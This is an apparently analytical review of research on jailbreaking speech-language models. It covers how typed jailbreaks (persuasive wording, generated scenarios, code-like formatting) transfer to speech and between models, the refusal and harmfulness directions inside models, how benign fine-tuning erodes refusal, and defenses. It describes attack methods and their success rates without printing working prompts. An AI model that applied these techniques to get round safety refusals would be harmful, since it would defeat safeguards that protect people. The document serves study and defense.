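Jailbreaks can transfer in three ways. A typed jailbreak may also work as speech in the same model. Different types of jailbreak, such as role-play and persuasion, may exploit the same weakness. And a jailbreak made for one model may work on another. Most evidence on the internal causes of transfer comes from text models and concerns attack types or transfer between models, so it bears only indirectly on speech.

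### Text jailbreaks read aloud

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and GPT-4o-audio. They ran three existing text attacks, then converted the resulting prompts to speech. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it helped with the request. The table shows averages over the five models.

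| Attack | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Persuasive wording | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Automatically generated scenarios | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Code-like formatting | 0.71 | 0.45 |

All three attacks lose some strength in speech but remain far more harmful than the plain request. Wang and colleagues also found, by measuring refusal rates, that jailbreaks mostly worked better as text.

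The study also tested four attacks designed for audio. The two that combine speech with typed text averaged 0.62 each, and the two that use only audio averaged 0.23 and 0.24. Spoken persuasion was the strongest audio attack on every model except InteractiveOmni, where both attacks that combine speech with text did better. The claim that converted text attacks often beat dedicated audio attacks therefore depends largely on persuasion.

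Audio-specific weaknesses can also be large. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports success rates of 16.5% to 37.6% on ten open models for three kinds of spoken attack that change the wording. Varying the voice and delivery succeeded for 45.8% of requests, but a request counted as a success if any of several recordings worked.

#### When the attacker can only use audio

Some voice assistants accept no typed input, so an attacker would have to develop a text jailbreak on another model. Chen, Yu and colleagues took prompts that scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models. Persuasion prompts averaged 0.71, generated scenarios 0.58 and code-like formatting 0.48. The two audio-only attacks averaged 0.21 and 0.27 on the same models.

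This comparison favours the text attacks, because it keeps only prompts that had already worked on one model, while the audio-only attacks were tested on all 100 requests. In the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, spoken code-like formatting scored 0.36 when the attack targeted that model directly, but 0.65 with prompts selected on Qwen3-Omni. Easier requests or stronger prompts could explain the increase. The test still shows that a text jailbreak can work when it is spoken to a different model.

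### The argument from similar representations

Developers train speech-language models to represent spoken words much like typed ones. Chen, Yu and colleagues argue that this alignment also carries the weaknesses of text over to speech, an effect they call the "alignment curse". The argument has three steps when applied to refusal.

| Step | What the study provides |
|---|---|
| Typed and spoken jailbreaks produce similar activations | Estimates for two models |
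| Similar activations affect the refusal mechanism in the same way | No direct measurement |
| The jailbreak therefore also works as speech | Success measured in five models, cause inferred |

To measure similarity, they compressed the activations to 15 numbers each and trained a classifier to tell speech from text. Let $p$ be the probability the classifier assigns to "speech" for a given spoken activation. Their estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is an average over all the spoken activations:

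$$\text{estimated KL} = \text{average of } \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The divergence is 0 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5 and about 2 for one that always assigns a probability of 0.88 to the correct answer for speech.

They then prove that if the true divergence is at most $\delta$, the probabilities of an unsafe reply to speech and to text can differ by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points, and one of 0.22 allows up to 33 points. At 2 or above, the limit is 100 points or more, so the theorem gives no information.

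In the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, the estimated divergence was high in early layers and fell in the middle and late ones. It could still fall below 2 when the researchers changed the tone of voice, speaking speed or speech synthesiser. The next table gives final-layer estimates, the share of replies with no stock refusal phrase, and the harmfulness scores.

| Model and attack | Divergence | No refusal phrase, typed → spoken | Harmfulness, typed → spoken |
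|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, persuasion | 0.02 | 97% → 93% | 0.84 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, scenarios | 0.22 | 99% → 93% | 0.88 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, formatting | 3.33 | 98% → 93% | 0.62 → 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni, persuasion | 3.40 | 100% → 96% | 0.83 → 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni, scenarios | 3.13 | 99% → 95% | 0.94 → 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni, formatting | 3.37 | 100% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.21 |

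Harmfulness falls most in InteractiveOmni, where divergence is high for every attack, and least for the attack with the lowest divergence. But in Qwen2.5-Omni, harmfulness falls by almost the same amount for the scenario and formatting attacks (0.25 and 0.26), even though their divergences differ by a factor of fifteen.

The share of replies without a refusal phrase hardly changes between text and speech in any row. Even where the classifier scores the two very differently, the spoken jailbreak seems to prevent refusal almost as well as the typed one, but gets a less harmful answer. The gap may therefore depend more on how well the model understands the spoken prompt than on whether its refusal mechanism fails. Phrase matching is unreliable, however. On plain spoken requests, 38% of InteractiveOmni's replies contained no stock refusal, but its average harmfulness score was only 0.09.

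*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026), a text study, shows that a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Rewriting Arabic requests in Latin letters lowered the average refusal rate across ten models from 93.2% to 25.4%, but 64.2% of replies to the rewritten requests were off topic. Across three kinds of rewriting, specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of any model's replies.

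#### What the divergence can't establish

The theorem requires a representation that fully determines the reply. Reducing each activation to fifteen numbers discards information that might affect the reply, and this can lower the true divergence but not raise it. Speech and text could therefore have a low divergence in this compressed form and still differ in a component that affects refusal. For the same reason, the 10-point limit for persuasion isn't guaranteed to hold for the full model, even though the observed difference of 0.09 is within it.

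The method also compares the typed prompts as a group with the spoken prompts as a group, so a low divergence doesn't show that each spoken prompt resembles its own typed version.

Plain requests also had a low enough divergence for the theorem to apply, and the models mostly refused them in both text and speech. So alignment between text and speech may carry over refusals as well as jailbreaks. Chen, Yu and colleagues call this alignment a sufficient condition for transfer and do not claim that it is the only cause.

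Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction computed from text also affected how Qwen2.5-Omni responded to plain spoken requests, which gives some support for the missing middle step. They did not test jailbreaks, which might weaken refusal through something other than that direction.

### Does the model transcribe the jailbreak first?

Another possible explanation is that the model converts speech into something close to a transcript, then responds to it as it would to a text jailbreak. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) found evidence of such a transcript in tasks unrelated to refusal.

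Billa compared speech-language models with cascades in which Whisper transcribed the speech and each speech model's own backbone answered. When classifying news topics, Ultravox and its matching cascade had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both got a topic wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on three tasks that a transcript should be enough to solve.

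Billa also used the logit lens to read words from Ultravox's last layer and gave them to a separate copy of its backbone. The copy's topic labels agreed closely with Ultravox's own (kappa 0.94), but agreement fell to 0.14 for sentiment. The recovered words were enough to identify a topic, but often not enough to judge sentiment, where one missing "not" can reverse the answer. A jailbreak can also depend on exact wording, so the topic result doesn't show that the recovered words would preserve it.

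Removing the directions that best predicted the text reduced accuracy to almost zero in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it much less. But accuracy also fell to zero on a two-choice task, where guessing would give about 50%. The models had probably stopped producing valid answers, so the removal may have damaged both their internal transcript and their ability to write.

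The layer where refusal is most affected is also hard to reconcile with a literal transcript. In Ultravox, only 8% of the words read at layer 20 matched the real transcript, compared with 34% at the last layer. Yet Foo and Lee found their largest effect on refusal at layer 20 in an earlier version of the model. The model may represent what the words mean before the logit lens can read them. In Qwen2-Audio, a trained probe recovered about half the characters from the first layer onward, even when the logit lens found almost nothing. Sternberg and colleagues likewise used a linear probe and found the right word among the top ten candidates for over 80% of spoken words, even though their models had received no transcription training.

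The transcription and alignment explanations partly overlap. Chen, Yu and colleagues treat a cascade as the extreme case of alignment, with a divergence of zero. The text attacks that failed to transfer to speech in their work also fit both explanations. A speech synthesiser may skip the symbols and line breaks in a code-like prompt or read them out as words, so neither a speech-language model nor a transcriber would receive the original attack.

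Comparing replies to individual prompts would be more informative. If a speech-language model works from an internal transcript, it should fail on mostly the same spoken jailbreaks as a cascade with the same backbone. Ultravox would be a good model for this comparison, but Billa did not test refusals or jailbreaks.

### Do different jailbreaks act on the same components?

Evidence from text models suggests that different jailbreaks overlap in how they weaken refusal. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that every type of jailbreak it tested reduced the activity of components that favour refusal and increased the activity of components that favour agreement. The size of the effect varied between types.

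*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) went further by intervening with a steering vector. A vector computed from one type of jailbreak could prevent other types from working. Effective jailbreaks also suppressed a feature associated with harmfulness in most of the models studied. The steering result is good evidence that one vector can counter several types of attack, but weaker evidence that those attacks share a cause, because a vector that pushes strongly towards refusal might stop an attack regardless of why it worked.

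*HARC* (2026) reports larger differences between jailbreaks. It measured activations along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction while the model read three kinds of jailbreak. A persona-based attack lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request lowered the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal became active. A code-based attack lowered both. If these patterns carry over to speech, restoring the refusal component should work better against some spoken jailbreaks than others.

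The form of a request can also change which direction controls refusal, even within one model. Gemma-2-9B still refused some of the Arabic requests that Bin Safi rewrote in Latin letters, and removing the Arabic refusal direction reversed all of those refusals. But when Bin Safi replaced letters in English requests with digits, removing the English direction reversed only 29% of refusals. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the original direction reversed 0% to 2% of refusals. A model could likewise rely on different components to refuse a typed request and its spoken version, despite the overlap that Foo and Lee found for plain speech.

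### Do similar models fail on the same jailbreaks?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 20 text models with 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each of the 10,329 prompts and checked whether a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another.

To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the sets of all neighbour pairs in the two models, their similarity is

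$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|N_A \cap N_B|}{|N_A \cup N_B|}$$

If the models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

To test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests. In one of three pairs, this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the model it had copied, and transfer also improved in the other two pairs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but copying another model's answers also changes the style and content of replies, so similarity may not be the only reason transfer improved.

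Later work mostly supports the link. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between similarity and transfer for pairs of models from the same family, or 0.91 without one unusual model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy in using a Llama 2 model's activations to predict whether jailbreaks would transfer to its fine-tuned versions.

However, similar models don't fail on exactly the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that only 4.7% of 3,212 prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model tested. Transfer fell most when the base models differed, and different training data had a smaller additional effect.

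These findings make it plausible that similar representations help a jailbreak transfer from text to speech, where both versions pass through the same backbone. But the similarity measures use harmless prompts and compare whole representations, so they don't identify the component that a jailbreak affects.

Noise tuned to jailbreak one model seems to transfer to other models less well than jailbreak wording does. Chen, Kim and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, although both use Whisper encoders. A jailbreak that exploits fine details of one model's audio processing may depend on components that a text jailbreak never affects.

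### An experiment on both versions of a jailbreak

A direct test would start with harmful requests that a model refuses in both text and speech, but answers in both when the same jailbreak is applied. Researchers would copy one component's activations from the refused run into each jailbroken run and check whether the model refuses again.

The refusal direction is the obvious component to try. Let $r$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, $x_P$ the activation for the plain request and $x_J$ the activation for the jailbreak at the same layer. The restored activation is

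$$x' = x_J + (x_P \cdot r - x_J \cdot r)\,r$$

The intervention changes only the activation's position along $r$. If the plain request is at 10 and the jailbreak at 4, it adds 6 units. The target for each jailbreak would come from the plain request in the same modality, typed or spoken. Recovery would be the share of the lost refusal margin that the intervention restores.

The last position before the reply is a sensible place to intervene. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) tested models on recordings that conflicted with typed text. Replacing activations at this position recovered the answer supported by the recording 81% of the time on average. Replacing them at the audio positions never recovered it, but the runs contained identical audio, so there was nothing to restore.

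Researchers need to compare recovery with the effect of equally large changes along random directions and along an audio-specific direction. They could compute the audio-specific direction by taking the difference between spoken and typed versions of the same harmless requests, then removing any part that lies along $r$.

| Refusal direction, typed | Refusal direction, spoken | Audio-specific direction, spoken | Most likely explanation |
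|---|---|---|---|
| High recovery | High recovery | Little recovery | The jailbreak weakens a shared component |
| High recovery | Little recovery | High recovery | An audio-specific component matters in speech |
| High recovery | Little recovery | Little recovery | Speech involves some other component |
| Little recovery | Little recovery | Little recovery | The refusal direction is not the main cause |

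Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so high recovery alone wouldn't be enough. Wrapping the same jailbreak around a harmless request would be an important control. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, by lowering a plain request's value along the refusal direction to match that of its jailbroken version. If the model then answers in both text and speech, lowering that value is sufficient to stop the refusal. In both tests, researchers should score complete replies.

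The closest published experiments each lack part of this design. Foo and Lee intervened on typed and spoken requests, but used no jailbreaks. Djanibekov and colleagues, Chen, Kim and colleagues, and Qian and Li patched activations during audio jailbreaks, but did not repeat the intervention on a matching text jailbreak. Their attacks used tuned noise and changes of voice, which have no exact typed equivalent.

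A shared component would fit both the alignment and transcription explanations. To help separate them, researchers could run the same jailbreaks through a cascade with the same backbone. The comparison of adult and child voices suggested for plain requests would also help, because a transcript doesn't show who is speaking.

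## Can a model recognise a harmful spoken request and still answer it?

A model can give a harmful answer because it doesn't recognise that a request is harmful, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. Recognition here means only that the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a form that later layers can use. Researchers have separated recognition from refusal fairly convincingly in text models. In speech-language models, most of the evidence concerns the loss of refusal, and there is much less evidence that recognition survives.

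### Harmfulness and refusal in text models

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and signals the model to respond. The model has seen the whole request by the first of these tokens, but models refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers removed the template tokens. This suggests that refusal often forms at the template tokens.

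Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the template, they were more like those for harmless requests it answered. When the model mistakenly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for answered harmless requests at the first position and were more like those for refused harmful requests at the second.

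Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The table shows the pattern with their examples.

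| Request in the question | Direction added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | No |

The most revealing case is the bomb request with the refusal direction, where the model switched from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented danger should have kept the answer at "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to promote refusal words whatever the question. A reader of the LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer here and not a refusal, and one of the researchers agreed that the direction may simply elicit such words. The cake example can't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because "No" is both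 the correct answer and the word that the direction promotes.

Removing the refusal direction avoids this problem. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed it from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter text model. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score for moral judgement changed by only 0.02. This is limited evidence because the model refused few of the requests to begin with, and judging right from wrong is a broader task than spotting a harmful request. Still, the result is consistent with *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which reports that pruning the weights responsible for harmful replies left models largely able to detect and explain harm.

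The similarity between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found them most similar around layer 12 of 32 and most different in layers 20 to 28. It also measured activations while models wrote harmful replies. Rewriting a request had suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, but the signal became strong again during the reply. A model can therefore fail to represent a request as harmful until it has started writing the harmful reply.

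### Refusing what is unsafe and refusing what the model doesn't know

Models also decline questions they can't answer. If these refusals use the same direction as safety refusals, a signal along that direction doesn't necessarily mean the model has detected danger.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question asks about something invented, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another makes a similar request about a real and sensitive target. The other two are answerable versions of these. The researchers tested three text models with 7 billion (Qwen2.5) to 9 billion parameters, and versions they had retrained on both kinds of refusal.

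Son and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting activations on the answerable questions from those on the matching refused ones. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them. This projection follows directly from the cosine similarity, so it isn't separate evidence that the two directions share a component.

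The results from probes were less symmetrical. A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared part. The invented names could also explain the gap. A probe that learned to detect them would do very well on knowledge questions, as these probes did (about 95%), but poorly on safety questions, which contain no invented names.

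The two kinds of refusal diverge in the last layers, one towards words such as "illegal" and "privacy" and the other towards words about what information is available. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason. The order of the layers fits that description, but they would need to intervene at different layers to show that the commitment comes first.

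Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also studied ambiguous questions as a reason for declining. Working mainly with Qwen3-4B, they computed one direction each for ambiguity, missing knowledge and conflict with human values. Steering with any of them in the middle layers also affected the other kinds of refusal. This agrees with Joad and colleagues, whose 11 refusal directions all had similar effects when added.

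Itai and colleagues also compared two ways of making the question pairs. Some pairs shared a template and differed only in the phrase that should cause a refusal, while others came from unrelated datasets. Directions from the template pairs had consistently larger effects. Foo and Lee's spoken pairs aren't matched in wording this way, so their experiment would be worth repeating with template pairs.

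### Has anyone separated them in speech?

No published study appears to have used spoken requests to repeat the inversion test, the comparison of positions or the comparison with knowledge refusals. Foo and Lee cite the text findings as one reason for calling their direction refusal-linked, but they computed the direction only at the last position before the reply.

The comparison with knowledge refusals may matter more for speech than for text, because a speech-language model can also decline when it hasn't understood the recording. If apologising for unclear audio and refusing a dangerous request share a direction in the model's activations, a noisy recording could produce a refusal signal even when the request is harmless. Unintelligible recordings of harmless requests would be a simple control.

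The end of a spoken request is also harder to find. The last audio vector may well encode silence, and many experiments place a typed instruction after the recording. Researchers would probably have to read several positions to find where harmfulness is clearest.

Liao and colleagues come closest to an audio version. They used probes to tell successful jailbreaks from harmless recordings, and the logit lens to measure the total probability of refusal openers at each layer. In Qwen2-Audio, the probes improved towards the middle and later layers while the refusal probability stayed near zero. The other five models behaved similarly. Liao and colleagues call this pattern the "risk-to-refusal gap".

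The near-zero refusal probability is almost guaranteed, because Liao and colleagues selected harmful recordings that the models had answered. The evidence comes mainly from the probes, but the mismatch between the sources of their recordings weakens it. AEGIS, the defence they built on this finding, is a better test. A small network classifies the input from one middle layer and, if it classifies it as risky, turns on adapters in later layers that make refusal more likely. The original model's weights don't change.

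When AEGIS was trained on two collections of jailbreaks and tested on a third, it cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 2.6%. In Qwen2-Audio, it raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 21.9 points when the adapters were always on. The middle layer must therefore contain information that distinguishes many jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind from harmless speech. These results don't show that the model would use that information without the added network.

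### Fine-tuning on harmless speech

Refusal can also weaken without an attack. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless recordings, as a company might do to adapt a voice assistant. They froze the audio encoders and trained only small matrices added to the backbone (LoRA). The main dataset has 6,083 spoken factual questions, such as when scientists developed the polio vaccine.

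They expected the most damage from harmless clips that resemble harmful requests. To measure resemblance, they ran every recording through an encoder, averaged the output over time and scaled it to length 1. If $e_b$ is the resulting vector for a harmless clip and $e_h$ the vector for a harmful one, the clip's distance from harmful content is

$$d(b) = \min_h \left(1 - e_b \cdot e_h\right)$$

A clip with cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 to three harmful requests has a distance of 0.1, because distance is measured only to the nearest request. The researchers then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the clips.

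The kind of closeness measured depends on the encoder. A sentence encoder applied to transcripts of the clips measures closeness in meaning, WavLM measures closeness in sound, and Whisper's encoder measures a mixture of both. Matching by meaning gives understandable pairs, such as a factual question about the 9/11 attackers and a request about terrorist infiltration. Whisper's matches look arbitrary. For example, it places the polio question closest to a request for hacking instructions.

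The table shows what percentage of 520 spoken harmful requests from AdvBench got harmful answers. Each trained model used a quarter of the clips.

| Training clips | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.62 | 7.69 | 0.19 |
| Random | 5.38 | 13.85 | 5.19 |
| Closest in meaning | 87.12 | 20.19 | 9.42 |
| Closest in sound | 34.62 | 2.88 | 23.46 |
| Closest in the mixture | 33.08 | 21.35 | 30.09 |

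The rise to 87.12% in Kimi-Audio is the largest in the study and far from typical. Training on the closest half of the clips instead of the closest quarter gave 27.50%. The model that scored 87.12% on AdvBench gave harmful answers to 26.30% of the 939 harmful requests in SafetyBench, a broader set, up from 14.16% before training.

Roh and colleagues give one result per condition, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, a study of text models, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated each training run with three random seeds. Harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs that were identical except for the seed. Variation of that size could explain most of the differences in Audio Flamingo 3, but the jump in Kimi-Audio is much too large to be explained this way.

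Roh and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their encoders and projectors, but they also trained the models differently. They trained Kimi-Audio with a learning rate ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3, and for five passes through the data instead of three. These differences alone could make Kimi-Audio lose more of its refusals.

Closeness in meaning can't fully explain the 87.12% either. When the researchers added café noise to the training clips and selected by meaning again, the fine-tuned Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to only 0.96% of requests, compared with 18.46% when they added traffic noise. The spoken words were the same, so the sound of the clips must have affected what the model learned.

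#### Training on recordings or transcripts

Roh and colleagues repeated the training for two models with transcripts of the selected clips. The results below are again for the quarter closest in meaning, and all the harmful test requests were spoken.

| Model | Before training | After transcripts | After recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 2.12 | 20.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 16.35 | 9.42 |

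Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on the same questions made it safer when they were text and less safe when they were audio. The researchers tested only spoken requests, so training may mostly weaken refusal for the kind of input it uses, although in Qwen2.5-Omni, training on transcripts weakened refusal of speech more than training on recordings did. Roh and colleagues instead attribute the contrast to the models' front ends, as described earlier. Testing the fine-tuned models on typed harmful requests would help decide between these explanations.

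### The loss of the refusal signal

To see what fine-tuning changed inside the models, Roh and colleagues first computed a difference-in-means direction between refused and answered requests at each backbone layer of the original models, using activations at the last input position. After fine-tuning, they measured the average projection of the 520 requests onto the same direction at each layer.

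After training on recordings, most of the sharp rise across layers 20 to 26 disappeared.

| Model | Training clips | Projection at layer 26 | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 186 | 7.69 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Recordings, closest 25% | 34 | 20.19 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Recordings, closest 75% | 8 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 310 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Recordings, closest 25% | 37 | 9.42 |
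| Qwen2.5-Omni | Transcripts, closest 25% | 42 | 16.35 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, a smaller projection is associated with more harmful answers, and after training on transcripts both measures stayed close to their original levels or became safer. The association is weaker in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose projection fell by 88% after training on recordings, though it gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in ten. Roh and colleagues write that transcripts suppressed the signal more than recordings did, but at 25% the projection is slightly higher after transcripts than after recordings.

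The Qwen2.5-Omni direction is also a weak measurement. The original model gave a harmful answer to one request out of 520, so the direction is the average of 519 activations minus a single activation. If individual activations vary around their group's average by a typical amount $\sigma$, the error in the difference between the averages is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{refused}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{answered}}}}$$

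The standard error of the difference between the two group means is $1.00\sigma$ for Qwen2.5-Omni, with 519 requests refused and 1 answered, and $0.16\sigma$ for Audio Flamingo 3, with 480 refused and 40 answered. The Qwen2.5-Omni direction therefore contains whatever was peculiar to the one answered request, such as its topic or length. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the small groups but point out that the direction still separates the fine-tuned models clearly. A direction could do so by picking up some general effect of the training.

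Audio Flamingo 3 answered enough requests, but the 480 counted as refused may not all be refusals. They seem to include every request that didn't get a harmful answer, which would include any that got an irrelevant reply. Foo and Lee found that this model refused only 68% of harmful recordings in a test that also drew mostly on AdvBench.

Roh and colleagues also don't report projections for harmless requests, so the fall could come from a baseline shift in all speech. They didn't remove the direction or add it back, so the fall correlates with the lost refusals but hasn't yet been shown to cause them.

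### Does recognition survive the training?

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. Their main argument is that the encoder is frozen, so it gives the same output for a given recording before and after training. This rules out damage to the encoder, but it doesn't show that the backbone still recognises harm. The backbone has to turn the encoder's output into words and a meaning before it can represent a request as dangerous. Training altered the backbone, so it could have altered any of those steps.

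A probe for harmfulness in the fine-tuned backbone could close the gap, but Roh and colleagues analysed only projections on the refusal direction. They do show that the models kept most of their general ability. On a set of spoken reasoning problems, Kimi-Audio lost 5.3 percentage points and Audio Flamingo 3 lost 4.0, while Qwen2.5-Omni gained 0.7. The models evidently still understood speech, but these scores do not measure whether they still distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones.

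Cao and colleagues made the missing measurement in text models. They trained linear probes for harmfulness on eight chat models, froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. Like Zhao and colleagues, they read activations at the end of the request and at the end of the template. To compare versions, they divided the gap between the probe's average scores by the spread of the scores:

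$$d' = \frac{\text{harmful average} - \text{harmless average}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Retention is $d'$ after fine-tuning divided by $d'$ before. For instance, if the gap shrinks to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grows by a factor of 1.3, retention is 0.53/1.3, or about 0.41.

Fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 versions. At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 in those 84 versions and 0.87 in the other 54. Harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed where they were, and the harmful requests that a model answered moved furthest.

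The probes might partly detect dataset style, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. The pattern held on requests from new sources, although the probes were weaker there from the start. Cao and colleagues also say that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information found in its activations.

In their audio study, Roh and colleagues measured at the last input position, where a text model's harmfulness signal shrinks even when it remains intact at the end of the request. A collapse at that position would therefore look much the same whether or not the model still recognised the request as harmful. They also say that recognition survives in audio, whereas in text, fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. But Cao and colleagues found no such loss of detection in any of their text models.

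Plausibly, then, the fine-tuned speech models still recognise harmful requests too. Researchers could check this by training a probe on the original Kimi-Audio, freezing it and applying it to the version that answers 87.12% of harmful requests. The harmful and harmless recordings should share a voice and similar wording, and the probe should cover the audio positions as well as the last position. A simpler test would be to ask the fine-tuned model whether each request could cause harm.

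### Keeping or restoring refusal

Roh and colleagues also reversed the selection method and trained on the quarter of clips farthest in meaning from harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell to 3.27% in both Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, lower than before training. In Qwen2.5-Omni it rose from 0.19% to 5.19%, the same as with random clips. Selecting clips by distance in sound was less reliable, and Kimi-Audio's rate was 21.54% after training on 50% of the data selected this way.

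The type of training data may also matter. After fine-tuning on a dataset with written reasoning steps, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to at most 8.27% of AdvBench requests, hardly more than before. Roh and colleagues suggest that the reasoning lets a model correct itself, and show a reply in which Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply and then left out explicit details on ethical grounds. The reply is a written sign that the model recognised the request as harmful, but this model's refusals had barely weakened.

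Giving the fine-tuned models a typed system prompt with instructions to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests was more effective and needed no further training.

| Fine-tuned model | AdvBench, without prompt | AdvBench, with prompt | SafetyBench, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42 | 0.00 | 5.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09 | 0.58 | 5.92 |

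This test used a different Kimi-Audio model from the one that reached 87.12%, so the prompt's effect on that worst case is unknown. The result is still the study's best evidence that a model can still recognise harmful requests, because the prompt doesn't say which requests are harmful and a model that follows it properly has to identify them itself.

But a model that refused everything would get the same scores, and Roh and colleagues don't report how the prompted models treated harmless requests. The prompted models may have refused many of those too, since safety prompts have had that effect on other speech-language models. If they refused the harmful recordings but still answered harmless ones with similar wording, the backbone would have to represent the difference in a form it could use, regardless of any change to the refusal direction.
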